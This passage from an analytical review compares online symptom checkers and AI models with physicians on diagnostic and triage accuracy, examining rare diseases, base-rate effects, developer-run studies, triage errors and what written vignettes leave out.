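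Both studies probably undercount rare disease, because an error can't be counted until someone discovers it. Singh and colleagues searched for errors by looking for patients who came back unexpectedly, which works for a pneumonia that gets worse within days, but a rare disease can go unrecognised for much longer. Nishibayashi, Kanazawa and Yamada (2025), in *Evaluating Rare Disease Diagnostic Performance in Symptom Checkers*, cite an average diagnostic delay of five to seven years in the US and UK.

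### Why symptom checkers failed on uncommon conditions

Hill and colleagues found a much steeper drop than the 2016 study did. They ran 48 vignettes through 27 diagnostic symptom checkers, which listed the correct diagnosis first in 42% of tests on common conditions and 4% of tests on uncommon ones. Only seven vignettes were uncommon, and the team had added several Australian illnesses that foreign tools did not cover, so the 4% may exaggerate the problem. But even the first ten diagnoses included the correct one in only 8% of the uncommon tests, and that figure should have been much higher if the tools had covered these diseases but ranked them too low.

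The simplest explanation is that the tools did not include the diseases. Tools from overseas could not suggest Ross River virus infection, which mosquitoes spread in Australia, because their developers had never included it. Some symptoms were missing too, such as fever, which was not among the 28 main complaints that the Mayo Clinic's tool offered adults. Such gaps also caused errors on common conditions, but developers with limited time naturally cover those first.

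A program can also include a disease but have poor numbers for it. Nishibayashi and colleagues, who work for the Japanese symptom-checker company Ubie, explain that this is hard to fix because developers learn from users who later report their diagnosis, and few users have any given rare disease. Testing a tool properly on one disease takes more than 100 vignettes, but one set of 400 that researchers had used covered 254 diseases, with at most five vignettes each.

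Public databases of rare diseases help, but they often give only a broad range for how many patients have each symptom. "Frequent", for example, means 30% to 79%. A program that multiplies the likelihoods of three "frequent" symptoms could get a result anywhere within an 18-fold range (79 ÷ 30, cubed), which is enough to move a disease from the top of a list to near the bottom. For three of the eight rare diseases that Nishibayashi and colleagues studied, the database gave no symptom frequencies.

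The remaining cause is that the probabilistic tools deliberately rank diseases by how common they are. Putting the common disease first is usually right with real patients, but it is a disadvantage on a test where uncommon diseases appear far more often than in a clinic.

### Knowledge or test-taking

Andrew Fine suggested that training conditions doctors to look for rare and dangerous diagnoses, and he pointed out to Doyle that national board examinations test whether candidates recognise them. Such training may have taught physicians a lot about rare diseases, but it may also have led them to expect these diseases in written cases.

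Bayes' rule shows how much those expectations can matter. Suppose a common disease is 100 times as frequent as a rare one, and the patient's findings are 10 times as likely under the rare disease as under the common one. Then

odds in favour of the common disease = (how many times as frequent it is) ÷ (how many times as likely the findings are under the rare disease)

If one disease is 100 times as common as another in the clinic, but a patient's findings are 10 times as likely with the rare disease, the odds are 100 ÷ 10, or 10 to 1, in favor of the common one. A doctor who names the rare disease is therefore wrong for ten of every 11 clinic patients with these findings. In a test set with equal numbers of both diseases, the odds become 1 ÷ 10, and the same answer is right in ten of every 11 such cases. A symptom checker using perfectly accurate clinic frequencies would name the common disease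 and get most of those test cases wrong.

The 2016 vignettes included a high share of uncommon conditions, 19 of 45, and the physicians knew they were solving cases on a website. Anyone who has taken medical exams would expect more rare diagnoses in such cases than in an ordinary clinic.

Awareness of the test could explain all of the physicians' extra lead on uncommon conditions. If their accuracy had dropped 10 points there, as the tools' did, they would have scored about 60% and led by 32 points, the same as on common conditions. Awareness of the test would therefore need to have raised their score on uncommon conditions by only about 15 points. It would not explain their lead on common conditions, where expecting something rare can only lower accuracy.

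The true effect may have been smaller. Frequencies matter less when a case contains a strong clue. If the findings were 1,000 times as likely under the rare disease, that disease would still be 10 times as likely as the common one, even in the clinic. Many of the vignettes came from teaching material, which tends to include such clues. The tools also failed for reasons unrelated to frequencies, such as the missing diseases. The 2016 data cannot separate these explanations.

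A physician may also list a rare disease first because it would be dangerous to miss, even if it isn't the most likely diagnosis. If the patient has a 1 in 11 chance of having the disease, testing for it is worthwhile whenever missing it would do more than 11 times as much harm as the test. Top-1 accuracy assumes the list is ordered by probability, but some physicians may have ordered theirs by priority.

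### Reweighting the 2016 results

If the vignettes contained too much uncommon disease, the results can be recalculated for a realistic mix of patients. With 90% common conditions, physicians would score 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 75.5, or about 71%, and the tools would score 0.9 × 38 + 0.1 × 28.1, or about 37%. The physicians' lead would shrink only from 38 points to 34, because they were also far ahead on common conditions. This calculation assumes that the scores within each group of conditions would stay the same, which they would not if physicians had been adapting to the test.

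The same calculation undermines the long-tail argument as an explanation of the 2016 results. Among 1,000 such patients, physicians would name the right disease first in about 335 more cases than the tools would. Of those extra correct diagnoses, 288 would be in patients with common conditions and 47 in patients with uncommon ones. In 2015, the average tool got 38% of common conditions right, so the argument's premise that tools handle these conditions adequately was false.

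Counting every error equally is unfair to the argument, though, since its point is that errors in the long tail do more harm. Suppose that an error on an uncommon condition does *w* times as much harm, on average, as an error on a common one. Uncommon conditions then account for more than half of the harm that physicians would prevent when

*w* > (share of common cases × lead on common cases) ÷ (share of uncommon cases × lead on uncommon cases)

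With 10% uncommon conditions, that is (0.9 × 32) ÷ (0.1 × 47), or about 6. The break-even value depends heavily on the mix:

| Share of uncommon conditions | Physicians | Symptom checkers | Lead (points) | Break-even *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42% (the 2016 vignettes) | 72% | 34% | 38 | 0.9 |
| 33% | 72% | 35% | 37 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 71% | 37% | 34 | 6 |
| 1% | 70% | 38% | 32 | 67 |

Suppose that 1 in 100 errors on common conditions leads to serious harm, and 1 in 10 errors on uncommon ones. Then *w* is 10, and if uncommon conditions make up 10% of cases, they account for 62% of the harm that physicians would prevent. If only 1 in 20 errors on uncommon conditions leads to serious harm, that share falls to 45%. Both rates for uncommon conditions are invented, but neither is absurd, so the conclusion depends on *w*, which nobody has measured for these vignettes. The calculation also counts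 a wrong first guess as a missed disease, although the triage advice may still have been right.

Rarity is a poor guide to *w*. Newman-Toker and colleagues' figures imply that 56% of missed strokes and 59% of missed spinal abscesses end in death or permanent disability, although stroke is nearly 70 times as frequent. Some of that similarity comes from their method, which started from a single rate of harm per error and adjusted it for each disease. Pityriasis rosea is also uncommon, but it almost never causes harm. In a summary of the average patient paper, Massachusetts General Hospital (2025) proposes defining rarity by frequency and stakes together, so that a condition with severe, preventable harm in 0.1% of patients outweighs a benign one in 1%. Under that definition, the long-tail argument becomes an argument about dangerous diseases. The 2016 study has better evidence for this version,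 because its result on acuity is firmer than its result on commonness.

### Recall and suspicion

The most serious objection to the long-tail argument is that computers are good at storing information about thousands of obscure diseases, while no physician can gain much experience of most of them. For *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a fairly simple program that compares a patient's findings with the profiles of 8,553 diseases. On this view, symptom checkers failed in 2015 because developers had put little effort into uncommon diseases, and physicians' advantage on those diseases should have disappeared first.

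Agarwal and colleagues' X-ray study supports the objection. They compared 227 radiologists with two AI systems on 79 possible findings. They measured how often, given two X-rays, a reader agreed with a panel of chest specialists about which was more likely to show a given disease. Guessing would score 0.5. Radiologists averaged 0.58. CheXzero, which had learned from X-rays paired with their written reports, averaged 0.67 and also beat the radiologists on the least common of the findings that all three could assess. The older CheXpert scored 0.72 on the 12 findings it was trained to detect, but those made up less than 60% of the positive cases. With 0.5 for each of the other 67 findings, its average fell below 0.54. Like many symptom checkers, CheXpert failed in the long tail because it covered too few conditions, and CheXzero's broader training method removed the problem.

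This evidence is weaker than it looks. For 45 of the 79 findings, the specialists did not think the disease more likely than not on any X-ray, so readers were scored on how they ranked patients who probably did not have it. Because ties count as half, a radiologist who sensibly answers 0% for a rare disease on every image scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Agarwal and colleagues caution that a ranking is not yet a diagnosis, and that choosing a threshold for action is particularly hard for rare diseases.

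Language models have since strengthened the objection. Parsons, in *Dr. ChatGPT is getting good at diagnosing*, cites a 2026 study in which OpenAI's o1 got 78% of a medical journal's complex cases right. But the strongest models that Jiang and colleagues tested still named only 16% to 22% of ultra-rare diseases correctly at the first attempt.

Defenders of the argument can reply that recalling a rare disease is different from suspecting one in a patient who looks ordinary. One of Massachusetts General Hospital's scenarios describes a young woman with fatigue and vague abdominal discomfort who turns out to have an ectopic pregnancy and an autoimmune blood disorder. Any doctor can recall ectopic pregnancy, but suspecting it is hard when nearly everyone with those complaints has something harmless.

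Physicians' accounts of their mistakes fit this reply. For *Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care* (2012), 202 physicians described what they had learned from diagnostic errors. Often the patient had common symptoms and the physician had first settled on a common, fairly harmless diagnosis. The most frequent lesson was to consider a particular disease whenever a particular symptom appears, such as heart disease in anyone with discomfort above the navel. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* also fits the reply. Physicians gave the wrong diagnosis in 52 of 111 attempts at five hormone-related cases, and lack of knowledge caused no larger a share of the errors on the rarer diseases than on the more common ones. In a case of primary aldosteronism, an adrenal disorder that raises blood pressure, 8 of the 13 wrong answers were ordinary high blood pressure.

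However, these studies describe physicians failing to suspect the disease. They show that suspicion matters, but give no reason to believe that physicians are better at it than machines. Machines may struggle with it too. In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five openly available language models the findings from 145 real hospital patients, about 128 findings per patient, and asked for the ten most likely rare diseases. Even the best model missed 60% of the diseases, although the prompt specified that the disease was rare. Those models were much weaker than the best models of 2026, and no physicians attempted the same cases.

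### Evidence that would settle the question

A fairly cheap experiment could show how much of the physicians' lead comes from knowing that they are taking a test. Researchers would randomly assign physicians to two groups and give both the same uncommon vignettes. One group would see them in a set like the one from 2016, and the other would see them scattered among many common cases with similar symptoms, in the proportions of a real clinic. If the second group were as accurate on the uncommon cases as the first, physicians would have a real advantage in knowledge or judgement. If the second group were about 15 points less accurate, the extra lead on uncommon conditions would have come from the test.

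To separate recall from suspicion, physicians and tools would have to attempt each case twice. In one version, they would receive all the findings and be asked to name the rare disease. In the other, they would start from an ordinary complaint, decide what to ask, and say whether anything unusual needed ruling out. If the tools did better in the first version but worse in the second, that would support the reply that physicians are better at suspecting rare diseases. If the tools did better in both, the reply would be wrong. Because anyone could catch every rare disease by suspecting it in every patient, the second version would also need to include patients with nothing seriously wrong and compare physicians and tools at equal false-alarm rates.

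Studying real patients would provide the best evidence but take much more time and effort. For a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 patients, researchers would have to enrol about 100,000 people to observe 100 cases. They would then have to record which diagnoses the physician and the tool each suggested at the first visit and wait, possibly for years, to learn who had the disease.

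## Newer symptom checkers against physicians, 2018 to 2025

Developers and independent researchers repeated the 2016 comparison several times with newer symptom checkers, often on the original vignettes. The best of these tools nearly matched or outperformed physicians, but the strongest results come from studies by the companies that built the top-scoring tool. Few of the studies broke their results down by urgency or commonness, and the two that did so for diagnosis tested no physicians. Every study, including the one published in 2025, used software from 2022 or earlier.

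### Babylon and the missing 15 cases

Baker and colleagues thought the 2016 comparison was unrealistic because the physicians had read a finished case, whereas doctors and symptom checkers normally have to ask for information. In June 2018 they staged mock consultations in which general practitioners (GPs, the British term for family doctors) played the patients. Their scripts marked what to volunteer and what to reveal only when asked directly. Babylon's system and a group of hired GPs questioned the same patients. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked or had worked for Babylon.

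On 100 newly written cases, Babylon's list included the right disease 80.0% of the time. The seven doctors averaged 83.9%, with individual scores from 64.1% to 93.8%. Three physicians also rated the lists without knowing who had produced them. One found only 52% of Babylon's lists acceptable, compared with at least 77% of each doctor's, but that rating improved markedly after the team retuned the system to give shorter lists.

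The team then tested Babylon and three doctors on 30 of the 45 vignettes from the 2015 audit. Babylon listed the right disease first in 70.0% of cases and the doctors in 75.3%. Babylon included it in the first three diagnoses in 96.7% of cases and the doctors in 90.3%. One case equals 3.3 percentage points, so both differences come to about two cases. The 95% interval around Babylon's 70.0% runs from roughly 52% to 83%, so Babylon did clearly better than the 2015 tools, which averaged 34%, but the interval is too wide to rank it against a doctor.

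The other 15 vignettes were outside the system's scope. Most concerned children or skin conditions. Another was a case of tetanus, which Babylon had not yet added to its model because the disease is so uncommon in the United Kingdom. If all 15 had counted as failures, Babylon would have scored 47% for its first guess and 64% for its first three, compared with 72.1% and 84.3% for the 2016 physicians on the full 45.

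Counting every case a tool doesn't cover as a failure is too harsh, since an adult with a cough loses nothing when a tool doesn't handle children. But leaving out a disease such as tetanus does matter to an adult who has it. If developers leave uncommon diseases out of a tool and testers then exclude the cases it doesn't cover, those diseases are never tested. Suppose a set has 60 common and 40 uncommon cases. The tool covers all the common cases but only half of the uncommon ones, and it correctly diagnoses 70% of the cases it covers. Physicians correctly diagnose 72% of all the cases.

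| Cases | Tool, all 100 cases | Tool, after dropping the 20 it lacks | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 70% | 70% | 72% |
| Uncommon | 35% | 70% | 72% |
| All | 56% | 70% | 72% |

On the full set, physicians lead by 2 points on common conditions and 37 on uncommon ones. After the exclusions they lead by 2 points on both, and the effect of commonness has disappeared although the tool is no better than before. The general rule is

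accuracy on all cases = share of cases in scope × accuracy on the cases in scope

The same rule applies to Ubie, the Japanese symptom checker from the previous section. Only 328 of the 400 vignettes in one test were in scope, so its accuracy on those has to be multiplied by 0.82 to give its accuracy on the whole set. For example, a score of 80% would become 66%.

Babylon's 100 new cases had this limitation from the start, because the writers took every disease from the system's own list. The doctors also had to choose their diagnoses from that list, which kept the raters from guessing whether a doctor or the system had written them. Baker and colleagues point out that this may have helped the doctors, since the list always included the right answer. But it also kept doctors from benefiting from their knowledge of diseases that Babylon's system lacked.

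### Developers testing each other's tools

A prototype called MidasMed scored highest in this period. Jones and Jones (2022), in *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy*, reported that it listed the right disease first in 93% of 30 publicly available vignettes and among the first three in 96%. They had developed it at Eureka Clinical Computing, where they both worked. One of their improvements was to let linked diseases explain a patient's symptoms together. For example, a clot in a leg vein can travel to the lungs and leave the patient with both a swollen leg and shortness of breath. A program that considers one disease at a time rates the leg clot and the lung clot lower because neither explains both symptoms.

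The 95% interval for 28 correct cases out of 30 starts at about 79%, so familiarity with the cases is a more likely explanation than luck. Schmieding and colleagues warn that the 45 vignettes from 2015 have long been public and that developers may have trained their tools on them. None of the other studies in this section tested MidasMed.

Studies that include competitors' tools are more useful because one company's test can be checked against another's. *How accurate are digital symptom assessment apps for suggesting conditions* (Gilbert, Mehl and colleagues, 2020) compared eight apps with seven GPs on 200 vignettes. Ada Health, which makes one of the apps, paid for the study and employed most of its authors, and four of the seven GPs had once worked for Ada's telehealth service. The GPs questioned a physician who played the patient over the telephone, and other physicians entered the cases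 into the apps. A panel judged whether each answer matched the agreed diagnosis, without knowing which app or GP had given it.

The GPs had the correct diagnosis among their first three in 82.1% of cases. The apps' accuracy depends heavily on whether the cases they did not answer are counted. Some apps turned away children or pregnant women, some did not recognise the main symptom, and some gave no diagnoses when the symptoms were severe. The last column below shows top-3 accuracy on all 200 cases divided by the share of cases for which the app listed diagnoses.

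| App | Cases with a list of diagnoses | Top-3, all cases | Top-3, answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 99.0% | 70.5% | 71% |
| Babylon | 51.5% | 32.0% | 62% |
| Buoy | 88.5% | 43.0% | 49% |
| K Health | 74.5% | 36.0% | 48% |
| Mediktor | 80.5% | 36.0% | 45% |
| Symptomate | 61.5% | 27.5% | 45% |
| WebMD | 93.0% | 35.5% | 38% |
| Your.MD | 64.5% | 23.5% | 36% |

The average app scored 38% on all cases and 49% on the ones it answered. The 49% is better for comparison with 2016, when the tools' scores also left out most unanswered cases. On that basis, the GPs led the average app by 33 points, the same as the physicians' top-3 lead in 2016. Ada trailed the GPs by 12 points, and the best tools of 2015 had trailed physicians by 13. The vignettes differed between the two comparisons, so the close agreement is partly coincidence, but there is no sign that the typical app had caught up.

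Every GP was more accurate than every app on the first guess. On the first three guesses, Ada's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of several of the GPs. The team based 64 of the 200 cases on real calls to NHS Direct, a former telephone advice line, and wrote the other 136. On the first guess, the GPs were 15 points less accurate on the cases from real calls than on the others. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that the cases from real calls were more ambiguous or involved a different mix of diseases.

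*Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers* (2024), written entirely by employees of the Doha company Avey, tested Avey's symptom checker and five others on 400 vignettes. Avey's tool listed the right disease first in 67.5% of cases. The three physicians who attempted the same cases averaged 61.2%, with individual scores of 49.7%, 61.3% and 72.5%. With so few physicians, the average depends heavily on each one. Without the lowest scorer, it would have been 66.9%, only 0.6 percentage points below Avey's tool.

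Avey's lead looks larger on the first three diagnoses, at 87.3% to 72.5%, but this measure put the physicians at a disadvantage because they evidently named few diseases per case. Their average accuracy barely rose when the cut-off moved from three diagnoses to five, and their lists contained a much higher proportion of relevant diseases than Avey's (69.5% against 43.7%). A shorter list doesn't improve top-3 accuracy, so comparing first diagnoses is fairer.

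The paper reports its competitors' results as the percentages by which Avey beat them, and their accuracy can be calculated from these. Ada listed the right disease first in about 54% of cases, and K Health, Buoy and WebMD did so in 24% to 28%. Ada's top-3 accuracy was about 71%, almost the same as in Ada's own study. Since a competitor obtained this result on different cases two years later, it is good evidence that Ada's figure was sound.

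Babylon's results did not hold up in the same way. Its top-3 accuracy was 96.7% in its own study, 32.0% in Ada's and under 3% in Avey's, where it produced no list of diagnoses for 351 of the 400 cases. Those failures are weak evidence of how well Babylon could diagnose when it did answer, but they matter to anyone who used it hoping for a diagnosis. None of the other studies here included Avey's tool, so its score has had no comparable check.

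### Common and uncommon conditions

The only published breakdown of accuracy by commonness comes from the Australian audit by Hill and colleagues, supported by a government research scholarship. Top-1 accuracy fell from 42% on common conditions to 4% on uncommon ones, but the audit included only seven uncommon vignettes and no physicians.

How common a condition was made much less difference to triage advice, which was right in 51% of tests on common conditions and 41% on uncommon ones. The 95% intervals, 46% to 55% and 22% to 45%, almost touch. A tool can give the right advice without naming the disease, so the gaps in coverage reduced the accuracy of the tools' diagnoses far more than that of their advice.

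The same audit compared eight tools whose suppliers said they used artificial intelligence with 19 that made no such claim. The eight tools listed the right diagnosis first in 46% of tests, compared with 32% for the others. All eight also asked for age and sex, which many of the others did not, so their higher accuracy may have come as much from having this information as from better methods.

Baker and colleagues used 100 cases that deliberately mixed common and rare diseases, then recalculated the results so that each case counted in proportion to how often its disease occurs in a year. Babylon's accuracy improved relative to the doctors', a further hint that physicians' advantage is greatest on uncommon conditions. But a few very common diseases dominated the recalculated scores, and missing just one of them sharply lowered one doctor's score. With different cases, the recalculation could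 easily have favored the doctors instead.

Avey's 400 vignettes could measure the effect of commonness much more precisely, because 222 concern common diseases and 178 less common ones. Even if the physicians' lead varied by 50 points from case to case, the margin of error would be about 10 points either way. For the 45 vignettes of 2016, it was about 15 points either way, even assuming much less variation. The Avey team posted a breakdown by commonness online along with the individual answers, but the article gives only overall scores. An independent group could use those files to test the 2016 result, though three physicians would provide only limited evidence about physicians in general.

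### Diagnosis by urgency

Two audits report how diagnostic accuracy varied with urgency, but neither tested physicians. One is the Australian audit, and the other is *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*, by Ceney, Tolond and colleagues (2021). The team, which included university researchers and the Sheffield company Methods Analytics, tested 12 tools in early 2020 on 50 vignettes, 44 of them unchanged from the 2015 audit.

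| Urgency of the case | Ceney and colleagues, top-1 | Hill and colleagues, top-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 30.9% | 27% |
| Urgent | 33.9% | 45% |
| Non-urgent | 38.2% | 39% |
| Self-care | 47.1% | 32% |

In the British audit, accuracy rises steadily as cases become less urgent, as it did in 2015. But the absolute figures are probably too low. Three of the 12 tools gave only triage advice, which leaves nine tools and at most 450 diagnoses, yet the percentages are based on 548. Based on 450, the tools' first diagnosis was correct in at least 39% of emergencies and 56% of self-care cases. The difference between the two stays about the same.

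The tools' diagnostic accuracy also varied greatly, from 22.2% to 72.0%, and tools that asked more questions tended to do better. The most accurate tool asked 46 questions on average and took more than three and a half minutes, while the least accurate asked fewer than ten. Ceney and colleagues did not find this relationship for triage. The top score nearly matches the 2016 physicians' 72.1% on almost the same cases, though the tool's 95% interval runs from 53% to 88%.

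In the Australian results, emergencies were again the hardest cases to diagnose, but self-care cases were the second hardest. Commonness alone could produce that pattern. Suppose five of the 13 emergencies and two of the ten self-care cases were uncommon, and tools scored 42% on every common case and 4% on every uncommon one. They would average 27% on emergencies, 34% on self-care cases and 42% on the rest, close to the observed figures. In the 2016 results, conversely, acuity could have produced the apparent effect of commonness. Seven uncommon vignettes are too few to tell which explanation is right in either study.

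### Triage of emergencies

Schmieding and colleagues, university researchers in Berlin and Jena, gave the original 45 cases to 22 triage tools in 2020. The median tool was right in 55.8% of cases, compared with 59.1% in 2015. Behind this small change was a large shift in the kind of errors, which is clearest among the tools that offered all three levels of advice:

| | 2015 (11 tools) | 2020 (17 tools) |
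|---|---|---|
| Emergencies sent to emergency care | 79% | 57% |
| Non-emergencies sent to emergency care | 32% | 13% |
| Self-care cases sent to emergency care | 18% | 3% |
| Self-care cases advised to stay at home | 46% | 46% |

The newer tools raised far fewer false alarms but missed 43% of emergencies. In 80 of these 86 errors, the tools still recommended seeing a clinician for non-emergency care; in the other six, they recommended staying at home. The median tool's overall accuracy in separating emergencies from other cases hardly changed (79% in 2015 and 80% in 2020). Developers seem to have made their tools less cautious without making them better at this distinction, which was a poor trade-off because under-triage is the more dangerous error.

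Turnover among the tools explains more of the drop than a change in scoring does. Only eight of the 15 triage tools from 2015 were still available, and five of those eight had improved their overall accuracy. The 2015 team counted a tool's most urgent advice, while the 2020 team counted the advice for the diagnosis listed first. This change does not explain the drop because it affected only three tools, two of which were not among the 17 in the table.

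Schmieding and colleagues compared the tools with earlier results from members of the public on the same cases, not with physicians. The median layperson recognised 73% of emergencies and correctly ruled out an emergency in 90% of the other cases. Four of the 22 tools did better on both counts. Five did better than the median layperson at deciding whether someone needed professional care, but no tool beat the median layperson on both decisions. A person with no medical training would therefore have gained little from the average tool, and might have done worse by trusting it over their own sense of urgency.

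The other audits found somewhat better results on emergencies. The tools gave the right advice in 71% of emergency tests in the British audit and 63% in the Australian one. In 10% of the Australian audit's emergency tests, the tool advised non-urgent care or self-care. Hill and colleagues report that one app, Family Doctor, recommended self-care for acute liver failure and a non-urgent appointment for a stroke.

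Some of the tests with physicians look more favourable to the tools, partly because of how they define safe advice. Gilbert and colleagues used a six-level scale and counted advice as safe if it was no more than one level below the reference answer. An app could therefore tell a patient who needed an ambulance to make their own way to an emergency department, and the advice would still count as safe. By this standard, the GPs and Ada each gave safe advice in 97.0% of cases. Symptomate scored 97.8% on the cases it answered, but Buoy and K Health scored only about 80%.

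Sutaria, Devakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the use of red flags by online symptom checkers*, tested whether four symptom checkers and four British primary care physicians could separate 14 cases that needed same-day hospital care from 37 that did not. They also counted how often each asked about red flags, which are symptoms that suggest a serious cause behind an ordinary complaint. Red flags for back pain, for example, include signs of cauda equina syndrome, a rare compression of the nerves at the base of the spine that needs urgent treatment. Two people without medical training entered every case into every symptom checker between August and December 2022.

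| | Emergencies recognised | Other cases correctly triaged | Red flags asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 92.9% | 90.5% | 26.6% |
| Babylon | 52.0% | 80.9% | 42.9% |
| Healthily | 80.8% | 72.6% | 60.4% |
| Symptomate | 82.1% | 89.2% | 17.5% |
| Average of the four tools | 76.9% | 83.3% | 36.9% |
| Average of the four physicians | 85.7% | 91.9% | 71.8% |

The physicians led the average tool by 9 points on both emergencies and other cases. The lead was statistically significant only on the other cases because there were so few emergencies, so this result does not show that the tools matched physicians on them. Ada did as well on emergencies as the best of the four physicians, while Babylon missed about half of them.

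At least one author is affiliated with Healthily, whose tool asked about the most red flags. The measure also somewhat favours physicians, who read the whole vignette before writing down what else they would ask, whereas a tool had only the information its user had entered. Results varied with who entered the case, and Ada asked about 14 of the 77 red flags in one run and 27 in the other. Sutaria and colleagues counted red flags only in the 37 less urgent cases and could not test whether a tool would have changed its advice if the patient had answered yes. This is why Ada could triage so well despite asking about few red flags. The study did not test the situation where missing a question would be risky, in which a patient has an ordinary complaint and one alarming symptom that nobody mentioned.

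### Whether the 2016 pattern held

In a 2019 systematic review, Chambers and colleagues concluded that symptom checkers were generally less accurate than health professionals, and that the evidence was weak because it rarely involved real patients, complicated cases or people in poor health. In a 2022 systematic review, Wallace and colleagues found that the tools named the correct diagnosis first in 19% to 38% of cases, depending on the study. They found that triage accuracy was higher but ranged from 49% to 90%, and warned that relying on the tools could endanger patients. Neither review had much evidence on how the physicians' lead varied with the type of case, because so few studies had measured it.

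Physicians clearly remained more accurate overall than the average symptom checker. The exceptions are individual products, and the evidence is strongest for Ada. It is harder to establish whether physicians' lead was still largest on urgent cases. In the 2016 results, symptom checkers became less accurate as cases became more urgent, while physicians became more accurate. The British audit also found that symptom checkers were less accurate on more urgent cases, but none of these studies published physicians' diagnostic accuracy by urgency, so they can't show whether physicians still did better on those cases.

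A rough substitute is to compare the 2016 physicians with the 2020 tools, since the British audit reused 44 of the 45 vignettes. With the corrected figures for the tools, the physicians' lead would be at most 40 points on emergencies and 9 on self-care cases, compared with 55 and 25 in 2016. The tools had apparently gained about 15 points on both kinds of case, so the physicians' lead was still about 30 points larger on emergencies. These figures are approximate because the two studies graded urgency by different rules, but they suggest that by 2020 the average tool was getting close to physicians on minor conditions and was still far behind on emergencies.

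However, the pattern reappeared in the same vignettes, so it may be specific to them. The Australian audit, which took 30 of its 48 cases from the same source, reproduced the pattern only in part. The one study that compared physicians and tools on triage separately for emergencies and other cases found that physicians led by the same margin in both. The effect of acuity on diagnosis is therefore consistent within one set of cases and has modest support beyond it.

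The evidence for an effect of commonness is even weaker, consisting of Babylon's recalculation and seven Australian vignettes that were not tested on physicians. Some of the other studies excluded out-of-scope diseases, which would have hidden any real effect. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers* repeats the ambiguous wording that had encouraged people to misread the 2016 letter. It summarises the letter as finding that symptom checkers were more likely to be right on low-acuity and common cases and physicians on high-acuity and uncommon ones.

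## What written cases leave out: examination, tests and questions

In the 2016 comparison, physicians and symptom checkers had to recognise appendicitis without anyone touching the patient's abdomen. Jones and Jones reprinted the case in both of its versions, the full one and the simplified one meant for symptom checkers:

| | Full version | Simplified version |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Girl aged 12 | Girl aged 12 |
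| Symptoms | Sudden, severe pain all over the abdomen, with nausea, vomiting and diarrhoea | Sudden, severe abdominal pain, with nausea, vomiting and diarrhoea |
| Temperature | 40°C | 40°C |
| Appearance | Looks ill | Left out |
| Abdomen | Tense, tender and guarded (the muscles tighten against the examiner's hand), with no bowel sounds | Left out |

A guarded, silent abdomen suggests that infection has spread through the abdominal cavity, which is a surgical emergency. Without those signs, the girl could easily have a bad stomach infection. The simplified version keeps the temperature, presumably because a parent could measure it.

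The physicians therefore worked from roughly the simplified content. It is unclear from news reports on the 2016 letter (Doyle; AJMC; Gregory, *Mind games*) whether the physicians read it as full sentences or abbreviated notes. Gregory reports that the research team doubted that the vignettes were as complex as real patients.

### How far the history goes

Jones and Jones quote a medical school saying that 90% of a diagnosis comes from the history, 9% from the examination and 1% from tests. *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis* (Hampton, Harrison and colleagues, 1975) is the best-known attempt to measure this. Physicians at a general medical clinic wrote down their diagnosis after taking each new patient's history and again after the examination. Two months later, the team compared both with the diagnosis finally accepted.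 In 66 of 80 patients (about 83%), the physician had reached that diagnosis from the history. The examination helped to make the diagnosis in seven patients, and laboratory tests in another seven.

The physicians had more than the patient's history, because they had also read a referral letter from the general practitioner, who might already have examined the patient. In 37 of the 80 cases, the final diagnosis was the one in the letter. Hampton and colleagues had excluded 40 patients with high blood pressure because their general practitioners had already diagnosed them from a physical sign. If those patients had been included and counted as diagnosed by examination, the history would have accounted for 66 of 120 diagnoses, or 55%. That figure is probably too low for an ordinary clinic, since this one had a special interest in high blood pressure and attracted such referrals.

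Later studies of similar patients gave similar results. *A study on relative contributions of the history, physical examination and investigations* (2000), from India, reported that the history led to the diagnosis in 77 of 98 patients. But Hampton and colleagues had warned against applying their figure outside an outpatient clinic, especially to emergencies, where physical signs may matter far more. The figure transfers poorly to emergencies because some patients cannot speak and the doctor may have no time for a long conversation, as the German review *Medical history taking and clinical examination in emergency and intensive care medicine* explains.

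Results from sicker patients support the warning. In 2011, a study by Paley and colleagues looked at patients admitted to an Israeli hospital from its emergency department (442 patients, according to HealthExec's *AIM*). According to The Hospitalist's summary, the history, the examination or both established about 60% of the correct diagnoses. Adding basic tests (admission bloods, a heart tracing and a chest X-ray) raised that to more than 90%. Only one resident physician took part, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. *Effect of Supervised Students' Involvement on Diagnostic Accuracy in Hospitalized Medical Patients* cites a study of 243 patients with chest symptoms in which only 41% of diagnoses were correct after the history, and the examination did not raise that figure.

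In both groups, tests may have mattered more than the physical examination. ACEP Now, a magazine for emergency physicians, notes that several protocols for assessing chest pain omit physical findings, and that a rectal examination adds nothing in nearly all injured patients. The main information missing from an urgent written case may therefore be an ECG or a blood result.

Examination and test findings do more to narrow a list of diagnoses than to start one. In *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* (1988), which covered 119 primary care visits, physicians thought of the correct diagnosis from the main complaint alone in 78% of cases and from the rest of the history in another 16%. The examination and quick tests mostly eliminated alternatives. Leaving them out of a vignette should therefore lower top-1 accuracy more than top-3 accuracy, because without them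 the correct diagnosis is often on the list but not ranked first.

### The same vignettes with the findings put back

In 2024, a team at Chiba University Hospital in Japan published a direct test, *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis*. They took the 30 vignettes from 2015 that had a single clear diagnosis and included examination or test results. They gave each one to ChatGPT twice, in separate chats, once with the history only and once with everything. The model was GPT-4 as it stood in June 2023, long since superseded. It named the right disease in 23 cases from the history and in 28 with the findings. The team's case-by-case results can be sorted by urgency:

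| Urgency | Cases | Right from history alone | Right with findings added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Non-emergency | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Self-care | 10 | 8 | 9 |

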